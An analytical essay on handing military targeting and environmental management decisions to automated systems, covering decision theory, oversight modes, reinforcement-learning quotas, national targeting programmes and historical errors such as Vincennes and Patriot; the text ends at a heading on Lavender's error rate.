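# Delegating Military and Environmental Decisions to Automated Systems: Arguments, Critiques and Evidence

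## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making, in war and in the management of nature, means letting software or a fixed formula make decisions that officers, ministers or wardens used to make one at a time. The practice predates the current excitement about artificial intelligence. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire on an incoming missile without an order, and several international fisheries bodies now use a formula to calculate, from monitoring data, how much tuna their members may catch. Newer software ranks people as possible targets or steers a drone onto an object that no operator selected.

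Some people want to hand many more decisions to machines and formulas, arguing that these would make fewer mistakes than people and start fewer conflicts. Critics answer that these decisions rest on value judgements no machine can make, and that automation gives power to whoever controls the system. Governments remain divided over automated weapons. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue working for two more years, but no start on binding rules.

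A decision has parts, and a machine can take over some of them while people keep the rest. Both camps tend to talk about "the decision" as if it were one thing.

### Prediction, judgement and action

The most useful account of those parts comes from economics. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treated recent AI as an improvement in prediction, and used "judgement" for the separate task of working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay then applied the idea to war in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and a longer journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021).

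In their scheme, a decision starts with data. Prediction supplies the missing information, such as what the dot on the radar is or how many fish there will be next year. Judgement is deciding what is worth having and what to give up for it. Action is carrying out the choice. Soldiers know roughly the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

A small calculation shows how far apart prediction and judgement lie. Suppose software puts the probability that a vehicle is an enemy rocket launcher at p. Compared with holding fire, destroying a real launcher gains B, and destroying somebody's delivery van costs C. On average, firing pays only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as saying that p must exceed C/(B + C). An officer who thinks the wrongful strike nine times as bad as the rightful one is good will fire above 90 per cent. An officer who weighs them equally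 will fire above 50. At a reading of 70 per cent one fires and the other doesn't, and no further reading from the sensor can show which of them has put the right number on C. (Plenty of people deny that a dead driver belongs on such a scale at all. The numbers only mark the place where values enter.)

Militaries have automated the parts of a decision one after another. Engines and long-range guns automated much of the action, digital sensors and networks then automated data gathering, and AI is now automating prediction. In Georgia Tech's summary of the 2021 article, Lindsay leaves open whether judgement comes next or whether some of its components resist automation.

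People can hand over judgement without a clever machine if they can state precisely, beforehand, which action should follow which condition. A single act of judgement then covers thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses point to one treatment, so a developer could write the treatment into the software. Diabetes and depression call for different care in different patients, so a doctor has to judge each case. The same distinction affects who holds power in an army, because judgement that people can specify in advance moves to the top of the organisation, while the rest moves down to whoever is on the spot.

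From this they derive a rough guide to when automation works. Machines suit tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics, while people are better suited to tasks with thin data and disputed goals, such as strategy. Combining a clear goal with thin data is dangerous, because a weapon can then carry out its instructions exactly and still hit the wrong people. The essay dates from 2020, and its forecasts of what AI would be good at are now more dated than its terminology. A program can now draft objectives and argue for them, but a commander who adopts those objectives still adopts the values behind them.

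### Rules, advice and learned behaviour

Delegating a decision to a machine can vary in two independent ways. The machine's output may come from a rule that people wrote or from a pattern that a computer extracted from examples or from trial and error. That output may then go to a person who decides, or it may take effect directly.

The lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars according to a rule people set in advance. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives when it finds a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People decided long before the flight that such radars are lawful targets, which signals belong in the library and how close a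 match must be. Which radar the weapon hits, and when, depends on what its sensor detects after launch. None of this requires machine learning, and A News notes that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI.

A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or predicts while a person formally decides. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from complex decision trees. Today's versions learn from large datasets to spot tanks in video or pick out useful phrases in intercepted speech.

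Learned systems can also act by themselves. Wood and colleagues cite a test in which the German company Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Gripen fighter, with a person aboard to supervise, in air combat against a second, piloted Gripen. Centaur had learned its manoeuvres through practice in simulation rather than following rules written by people.

Diplomats have spent years trying to define the boundary between support and autonomy. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts called the GGE on LAWS, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous under the draft if a person set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026 the 128 states in the underlying convention agreed on the basic elements of a definition, as Italy's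 Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that people planning an attack choose the target themselves when they pick out a particular enemy formation. The weapon is autonomous if they name only a class of objects and the system determines which of them to attack.

A July 2026 strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, and people and software may have shared the choice of target. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India (2026), operators directed a Russian drone towards the station, and its onboard image-recognition software then chose the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly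 confirmed the account.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role with three phrases. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves each action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself but the person can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The phrases describe how a weapon is operated more than what type of machine it is, since a crew can often switch the same weapon between modes. Outlook India adds that the phrases are not agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can step in before the weapon strikes.

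How much control a person keeps depends a good deal on time. A veto is useful only if the person has long enough to notice a problem, understand it and press the button. If the machine acts faster than that, the person is out of the loop in practice, even if they are officially on it.

Human approval can fail as a safeguard even when nobody is rushing. An officer who sees a name and a score, but none of the phone records behind the score, can check little more than whether the name is on the list. The officer also never sees the people the software left off, so most of the choosing happens before the list arrives. Wood and colleagues warn that software which recommends targets lets people offload the weighty part of the task, and that the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence,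 also makes acceptance more likely. According to an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute, it will become increasingly hard to separate the machine's prediction from the human's judgement.

An outsider could test whether an officer's approval is real or nominal by adding known errors to the list of names and counting how many the officer strikes out. This would be a better check than the approval rate alone, because an officer who accepts 99 names in 100 may be rubber-stamping, or may be careful and have a very good list. If the officer catches almost none of the errors, removing the officer would change little except the speed of the process.

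### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Proposals for automated management of nature rely heavily on it, and Centaur learned air combat this way. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) use a fishery to illustrate the method's five parts in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*.

- The states are the conditions the world can be in, here the amount of fish in the sea. The program usually gets only an observation of the state, such as a survey estimate, and the estimate may be wrong.
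- The actions are the things the program can do. In the fishery it sets this year's quota.
- The transitions are the rules, often partly random, by which a state and an action lead to the next state. The fish left in the water breed, and some years are better than others.
- The reward is the number the program receives after each step, in this case for the catch.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.95, a tonne of fish caught ten years from now counts for about 0.6 of a tonne caught today.

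The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that brought more reward. It ends up with a policy, which pairs each observation with an action. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, summed to the end of the period, where r₀ is the first reward and r₁ the next.

In this scheme, the reward and the discount factor count as judgement, and the transitions count as prediction. People write down the reward and discount factor before training starts. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used a "model-free" method, in which the program sets the quota directly from observations without forecasting the fish stock. A biologist can dispute the simulator, but the finished program contains no separate estimate of next year's stock to check.

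The researchers tested the program on a problem with a known mathematical solution, which is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water (0.5 on the model's scale) and catch the rest. Over 100 simulated runs, the program's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. But it left somewhat more fish than it needed to, especially when stocks were very large, which seldom happened in the simulations. Two systems can therefore earn the same score and still act differently in rare conditions. This matters much more for a fighter aircraft than for a cautious fishing quota. The researchers also gave the trained program the real figures for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock declined steeply. Its quotas were well below the actual catches, and it would have closed the fishery as the stock kept falling, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

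### Three cases

A ship's gun built to shoot down missiles, such as the American Phalanx, can be set to fire automatically. Its radar finds an approaching object, its computer compares the object's speed and course with set criteria, and the gun fires if they match. People make the judgements beforehand. The navy decides that anything meeting the criteria should be destroyed, and the captain decides whether the gun should be on automatic at a particular time and place. The machine then handles prediction and action within seconds. The crew can order it to hold fire, but a missile moving at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so the outcome depends mostly on the captain's earlier choice. The captain should consider any friendly aircraft nearby when making that choice. The chair of the Geneva talks said that what matters is what a system is capable of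 doing. On that reading, the gun would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew keep it on manual, although the GGE on LAWS draft left open the possibility of exempting some types of system.

In the second case, a machine produces a list of suggested targets. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system combines patterns of phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. In the official account of Israeli practice, reported by Outlook India, human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

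An officer who spends twenty seconds on each name on such a list gets through 180 names an hour and has no time to review anyone's phone records. The engineers decided months earlier which habits make a person look suspicious. Whoever set the cut-off score decided how much risk the army would take of a false positive, meaning a civilian marked as a fighter. This is the C/(B + C) of the earlier calculation, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The software then picked the individuals, and the officer approved them. If the same officer had an afternoon for each name and separate intelligence to compare it with, the officer would be making the decision, even with identical software.

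Setting a fish quota by formula looks like the most complete handover of the three. In the simplest version, the catch equals the estimated stock minus a target, and is zero if the stock is below the target. With a target of 0.5, an estimate of 0.8 allows a catch of 0.3, and an estimate of 0.45 closes the fishery. (The formulas for tuna are more elaborate.) Governments argue once about how much fish to leave, considering jobs and risk as well as biology. After that, scientists supply a new estimate each time the quota is due, and the formula sets the quota without anyone making a new decision. Yet anyone can check the arithmetic, and governments can still reject the result before the boats go out, though doing so causes them some political harm. People have given up more of the routine choice here than with the target list, but they have a much better chance of catching a mistake.

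An objection that fits one of these cases may not apply to the others. Wood and colleagues argue that most critics of military AI attack "AI" in general without naming the system they mean. They survey uses ranging from target lists to aircraft maintenance and email assistants, and the problems differ from one to the next. Face recognition raises worries about ethnic bias, while software that transcribes intercepted speech may misread a harmless local expression. With target lists, the concern is that people will offload their choices to the machine. For a missile that finishes its attack alone after losing its radio link, the main question is whether it is reliable. Wood and colleagues want writers to name the system and, as far as possible, to drop the word AI.

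That is good advice for errors and their remedies, but some objections are more general. Anyone who believes that only a person looking at the particular case may weigh a life against a military gain is objecting to judgement fixed in advance. That objection applies to Lavender's cut-off score, and it would apply equally to a weapon without AI if people might be near its target.

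## The proposals and the argument behind them

Defence ministries, ecologists and artists have all proposed handing more decisions to machines. The military proposals have budgets and deadlines, while the environmental ones are closer to thought experiments. Military planners mostly complain that people are slow. The ecologists would like some places to run without people altogether.

### The American targeting doctrine

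In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new version and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter covers the future of targeting. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action. The Pentagon foresees a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The argument is that an enemy might force the United States to adopt these systems, whether or not they choose targets better than officers do.

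The Pentagon's claims about quality, which appear elsewhere in the doctrine, are more modest. AI should fill gaps in intelligence, improve the data on each target and check whether reports from several platforms agree. The Pentagon also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

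A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about future practice. But the official's guarantee of a human in the loop covers only critical decisions, so its scope depends on who determines which ones are critical.

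The Pentagon has since begun to build an organisation for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

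Britain's Ministry of Defence announced its Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. The government committed £1 billion to it and promised a basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of connected systems in which sensors detect a threat, "deciders" work out what it is and how to respond, and "effectors", such as jets or artillery, carry out the response. Officially, the web is a decision-support system for human operators.

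POST gives two invented examples. In one, a warship detects drones approaching a British island base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest passes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The system informs a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The example ends before anyone gives an order to fire. A commander presumably still gives it, but by then the machines have found the target, confirmed it and chosen the weapon, so the commander has little left to do except agree or refuse.

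The project's planners put speed first. By 2030 they want British forces to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from RUSI, a London defence research institute. The army's part of the web is a programme called Asgard. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision software for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry expects Asgard to help make British forces ten times as lethal over ten years.

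One of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill criticise this in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026). In passages quoted by UK Defence Journal, they argue that safeguards add steps, which take time even when software performs them. They are right about any check between spotting a target and firing at it. However, lawyers can do some of their work months earlier, such as approving a class of target or listing buildings that nobody may strike, and this adds almost no delay on the day. But a lawyer working that far ahead cannot know whether a family will later move into a target building.

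Official British policy still requires human involvement. Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A 2022 policy document calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. But in a May 2026 interview for the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that there must be a human in the loop, and also that Britain must be able to take the human out when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He saw no conflict with existing policy. He may be right, since the policy sets no minimum, and an official could argue that very little involvement is appropriate in some contexts.

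The Ministry of Defence is also reviewing its regulations. Its *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) cites the need for a system "as permissive and simple as possible".

People inside British defence disagree about how much the targeting web will change. One senior policymaker told the RUSI researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That is a fair description as long as people make the decisions. But the same connections between sensors and weapons would also work with software that made the decisions itself, so a later government could remove people from those decisions without building a new system.

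### A wild place run by software

Conservationists already use partly automated machines to re-seed land and kill invasive species. In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) note that keeping a place wild now takes a great deal of human work. They ask whether a deep-learning system, meaning software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, could sustain natural processes at chosen sites without direct human intervention.

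In *Decision Trees*, an essay in Real Life, Jason Rhys Parry describes how automated environmentalism might work. Sensors would track changes in the landscape, and software would compare them with forecasts and choose a response. Drones might then sow seeds to adjust the nitrogen in the soil, or robots might gradually alter a river's course as the sea rises. In theory, the system would also discover methods that no conservationist had thought of, as a program from the AI company DeepMind found new strategies in the board game Go.

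The "autonomy" in the paper's title refers to the autonomy of the place, which the machine is meant to protect. But people would still choose the sites, build the robots and tell the system what to preserve, so human purposes would shape a marsh that robots maintain every night, even if nobody visits it.

Victor Galaz and a colleague replied in *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* that people must be able to see how such a system reaches its decisions. Parry warns that the more sophisticated learning systems are often the hardest to understand. If the software began to destroy a plant that local botanists consider harmless, it might have detected a threat they missed, or it might have misidentified the plant. Unless the botanists could examine how it made the decision, they might not find out which until the plant was gone.

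Transparency would not settle what the system should aim for. Parry points out that an ecosystem, unlike Go, has no rule for deciding who has won. His example is *Asunder*, a 2019 work by the artists Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén. It simulates an "environmental manager" that proposes changes to keep the planet within safe limits, such as moving Silicon Valley to the lithium mines of Chile. An artwork that mocks such systems is poor evidence of how a real one would behave, but it shows how much people leave unsaid when they give an instruction such as "keep the planet safe". Parry worries more that the programmers would become the real rulers of the landscape, deciding which species live and die.

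### A forest that owns itself

In 2016 the artists Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire proposed a different arrangement, which they called terra0. In Parry's summary of their paper, *Can an Augmented Forest Own and Utilize Itself?*, the owners of a forest would transfer it to a computer program. The program would use satellite images and other monitoring to estimate the forest's extent and economic value, and would manage it at a profit. It would gradually repay the former owners and could then start buying neighbouring forests.

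Profit is easy to write down as a goal, but the program's decisions depend heavily on how future profit is discounted. If such a program used the discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier fishery example, leaving a tree standing for another year would pay only if the tree's value grew by more than about 5.3 per cent, because 1.053 × 0.95 is roughly 1. An old oak that gains 2 per cent a year would be worth more as timber today. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent and the oak stays. The programmer who chose the discount factor would therefore have decided whether old trees like this one were felled, perhaps without considering them.

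Parry considers what could go wrong with terra0 and compares it to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. He would still like software to represent forests, using signals from the plants and animals themselves. This resembles the lawyer Christopher Stone's 1972 argument that human guardians could speak for trees in court. A court can question a human guardian and replace one who does the job badly, but a program that owned the forest outright would be harder to remove.

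### The argument in five premises

Supporters of these proposals draw on different parts of one larger argument for delegation, and none of the proposals comes with all of it. Defenders of robot soldiers, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and supporters of automated nuclear retaliation also draw on parts of it. The full argument has five premises.

1. People decide these matters badly. They panic, tire, favour their own interests or act too late.
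2. A machine would make fewer serious errors.
3. Conflict would fall, because automated forces would deter attacks or because a fixed rule would leave people less to fight over.
4. People can write down their aims well enough for a machine to pursue them.
5. Someone stays answerable for the results, and nobody gains undue power.

If all five are true, the case for delegation is strong. Some of them do less work than they seem to, though. That people decide badly is no reason to replace them unless the replacement is better, and it matters why they decide badly. Parry contrasts the excellent instruments that now monitor the planet with the feeble response of governments, nearly fifty years after the first UN summit on the environment. Those governments did not lack predictions. They had the data and chose not to act on it, so a better forecast would not help, and only a real transfer of authority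 would. But a government that refuses to cut emissions is unlikely to give power to a machine that would cut them. (Governments do sometimes bind themselves in this way, as they have with formulas for tuna quotas.)

The premise about errors could refer to their rate or their number. Suppose people carry out 100 strikes and get 10 per cent of them wrong, for 10 wrongful strikes. Software that gets only 5 per cent wrong halves the error rate, but if it also lets them carry out 1,000 strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises to 50. The error rate would have to fall to 1 per cent to keep the total at 10. Critics in Computer Weekly's report warn that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a large enough fall in the error rate would prevent it, and extra strikes might conceivably shorten a war. But an army that seeks a tenfold increase in lethality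 cannot promise fewer civilian deaths just because its error rate is somewhat lower.

Somalia shows how hard it is to test such claims. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces there in the two years before the Pentagon introduced Maven, an AI system for finding targets, in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The civilian deaths it recorded rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter summarising an investigation by The Intercept. The United States also loosened its targeting rules in the same period and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so the figures cannot isolate Maven's effect.

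Each proposal relies on different premises. The case for Britain's web needs the fewest, as long as people actually make the decisions, because the software then only has to help them. Its planners add a version of the claim about conflict, since POST lists deterring adversaries through faster reactions among the ministry's aims. If ministers regularly used the exception that Carns wants, the web would also require written aims that remain sound in battle and a convincing answer about who is responsible.

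The American doctrine needs both of those once AI initiates attacks. A person monitoring the system can compensate for some of its errors if there is time to intervene. A fully autonomous weapon has no one to do this, so its designers must get the aims right beforehand. The doctrine's case for such weapons does not depend on conflict decreasing, because it concerns how to fight a war that has already started.

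Even excellent wardens would make a place less wild simply by managing it, so Cantrell and colleagues don't need the claim that people decide badly. Their plan depends heavily on the claim that aims can be written down, since someone has to define wildness for the machine. It also requires the machine to avoid irreversible errors, such as wiping out the last population of a plant.

The most serious problems with terra0 concern responsibility and power. If a rotten tree falls on a neighbour's house, the neighbour will want to hold a person responsible, but the forest's owner is a program. Parry cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who has argued that current rules on corporate charters would allow an algorithm to own property and even spend money on political campaigns. A forest that bought neighbouring land could therefore gain political power, and whoever wrote its code might have considerable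 influence over what it did.

### Quality and speed

Supporters of military automation often conflate two arguments. One is that machines make better decisions than people. The other is that people are too slow to face an automated opponent, however good their judgement. The second argument can succeed even if machines make worse decisions than people.

A machine that is less accurate than a person can still do better overall if the person often runs out of time. Suppose a person has enough time in a fraction t of cases, and in those cases makes the right decision with probability h. Suppose also that a machine is always in time and is right with probability m. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, the machine does better whenever m is greater than t × h. For example, a person who has enough time in half of cases, and is right in 95 per cent of those, succeeds in 47.5 per cent of all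 cases, so a machine that is right 60 per cent of the time does better.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that being late is as bad as being wrong. That is close to true for a crew with a missile coming at their ship. An older briefing from POST cites an estimate that 89 countries have automatic air defences. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an essay prompted by the 2026 war with Iran, treats these defences as the closest precedent for AI targeting, though a narrow one. But if an officer takes too long to attack a suspected weapons store, the army may lose an opportunity or the store may still be there the next day, whereas a wrong decision to attack kills the people inside. The success of automatic guns at sea therefore does little to support automatic attacks on buildings.

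"Too slow" can also refer to separate problems, such as an operator losing the connection to a drone. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts this link, and AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when that happens, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The drone could instead break off the attack, which would be safer for bystanders but would let the enemy defeat it with a jammer.

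Jamming makes autonomy useful, but it may also make autonomous targeting less reliable. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones accidentally struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, according to one theory within the Latvian military, the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them.

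Some proposals respond to the large number of targets. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, proposes to raise the alliance's targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding staff. Tollast and colleagues argue for delegating to human commanders. They argue that if there are hundreds of strikes a day, ministers and senior officials will have to let mid-level or even junior commanders authorise most of them. They accept that these commanders will sometimes cause serious civilian harm, and that ministers will bear the political consequences.

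The number of targets is also partly a choice. One European general described a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, a figure no enemy imposes. By some reports, American forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Tollast and colleagues observe that the campaigns in Iran and Gaza were historic in speed and scale, but that neither can yet count as a strategic victory. Striking faster therefore does not guarantee winning. Both campaigns were fought against much weaker opponents, so they provide little evidence about a war between two automated armies.

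The argument from speed depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent can use the same argument. If Britain automates because Russia might, Russia has a new reason to automate. Once both have done so, neither is faster, and both have less time to notice mistakes. A treaty that restrained both sides would make the argument much weaker. More than 100 states pushed for a new law at the Geneva conference in November 2026, but Russian objections blocked the mandate to negotiate one. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries that resisted, according to Banner and Backbone. The best reply for those governments is that an enemy could cheat. A drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, and the difference may be a line of software that no inspector will see.

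Cantrell's marsh and terra0's forest have no automated opponent. A warden usually has time to read a report and decide what to do about invasive plants or toxic algae, even when they spread too quickly to wait for a committee meeting. The case for delegating the care of such places therefore has to rest on the quality of the decisions rather than their speed.

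## Do machines make fewer mistakes in the use of force?

Speed aside, the case for automating force rests on the premise that machines would make fewer serious errors than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has defended that premise in more detail than almost anyone else. His 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, describes a robot designed to obey the laws of war, and his 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, condenses the argument. Arkin does not expect such robots to behave perfectly, but he is convinced that they could behave better than people do and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

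### Arkin's argument

Arkin points out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that fails to stop, because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait, and a commander could even sacrifice it to find out who was in the car. Arkin also expects robots to carry better sensors, combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and be free of fear and anger. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new facts to what they already believe. A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report abuses, which might make them rarer.

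*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes a governor, which is software that checks each shot a robot proposes against a set of coded rules. If the shot would break a rule, the governor blocks it, returns the problem to the planning software and alerts the operator.

Arkin's main evidence that human conduct leaves room for improvement is a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property needlessly or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were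 nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and violations were also more common among troops who had lost a team member.

This is good evidence that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but much weaker evidence about mistakes, since none of the findings Arkin reproduces shows how often a soldier shot the wrong person. An army without cruelty could still bomb the wrong house. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family. Officials had said that it destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, as The New York Times recounted in an investigation of American air wars. The strike resulted from a misidentification, and anger played no obvious part in it.

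A robot without emotions would also lack a soldier's reluctance to kill, unless someone programmed it in. Arkin himself cites an American study of 400 infantrymen in the Second World War, in which only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since doubted that its author, S. L. A. Marshall, collected those figures systematically. If the finding is even partly right, soldiers' reluctance to kill has spared a great many people, including civilians.

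The point about self-protection is sound, but it applies to any weapon without a crew on board. A pilot steering a drone from Nevada is in no danger either, and Arkin notes that armies had already blamed drone crews for civilian deaths by 2010. So an army can have this benefit while humans still make the decisions, and the benefit alone has not prevented serious errors. Commanders will also not always want the robot to wait, because if it is guarding a convoy, waiting puts the people in the trucks at risk.

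The governor has a more basic limitation: a rule against firing on schools blocks a shot only if the system has identified the building as a school. Arkin acknowledges this, listing better ways to tell fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with translating treaties into code. Image recognition has improved enormously since he wrote, but even a very detailed image cannot show whether a man is carrying a rifle to fight or to guard sheep.

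### False positives when targets are rare

A system that looks for fighters can miss some of them (false negatives) or wrongly mark civilians as fighters (false positives). An army can usually reduce one type of error by changing the score at which the system flags someone, but this increases the other.

Suppose software scans 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The second column of the table shows what happens if engineers cut that 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent and change nothing else.

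| | 5% of civilians wrongly flagged | 0.1% of civilians wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Fighters missed | 100 | 100 |
| Civilians flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 15% | about 90% |

The first system classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, but about 85 of every 100 people it flagged would be civilians. There are 99 civilians for every fighter, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of fighters. If b is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters caught and f the share of civilians wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is sb/(sb + f(1 − b)).

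An error rate measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to errors in another. The first system's flags would be right about 95 per cent of the time on a stretch of front line where half the people present are fighters, but only 15 per cent of the time in a city. The stricter officer in the earlier example, who fires only above 90 per cent, could act on the flags at the front but should ignore them in the city. Even the much better system in the second column only just meets that officer's standard in the city.

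### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The navy's investigation found that Aegis, the ship's combat computer, had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and broadcasting a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported a descent and a military code.

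Arkin uses the case as his example of scenario fulfillment, and it supports him fairly well, since the sensor data were right and people under stress misread them. The ship's displays were partly at fault, though, because they did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A sailor had to work that out by comparing successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have fired depends on the criteria programmed into it, so the disaster does not show that the computer would have decided well.

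Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, went wrong in nearly the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria for that type of missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on reacting to threats than on recognising false alarms.

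Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after batteries falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The false track was a machine fault, but the mismatch between the officer's intention and the system's setting was a human error, or at least a fault in how people had organised the work.

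The Patriot deaths also illustrate the arithmetic in the table. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with at least eight successes, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down amount to only about one in 20,000 sorties, but nearly a fifth of the roughly eleven Patriot engagements.

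### Lavender's reported error rate

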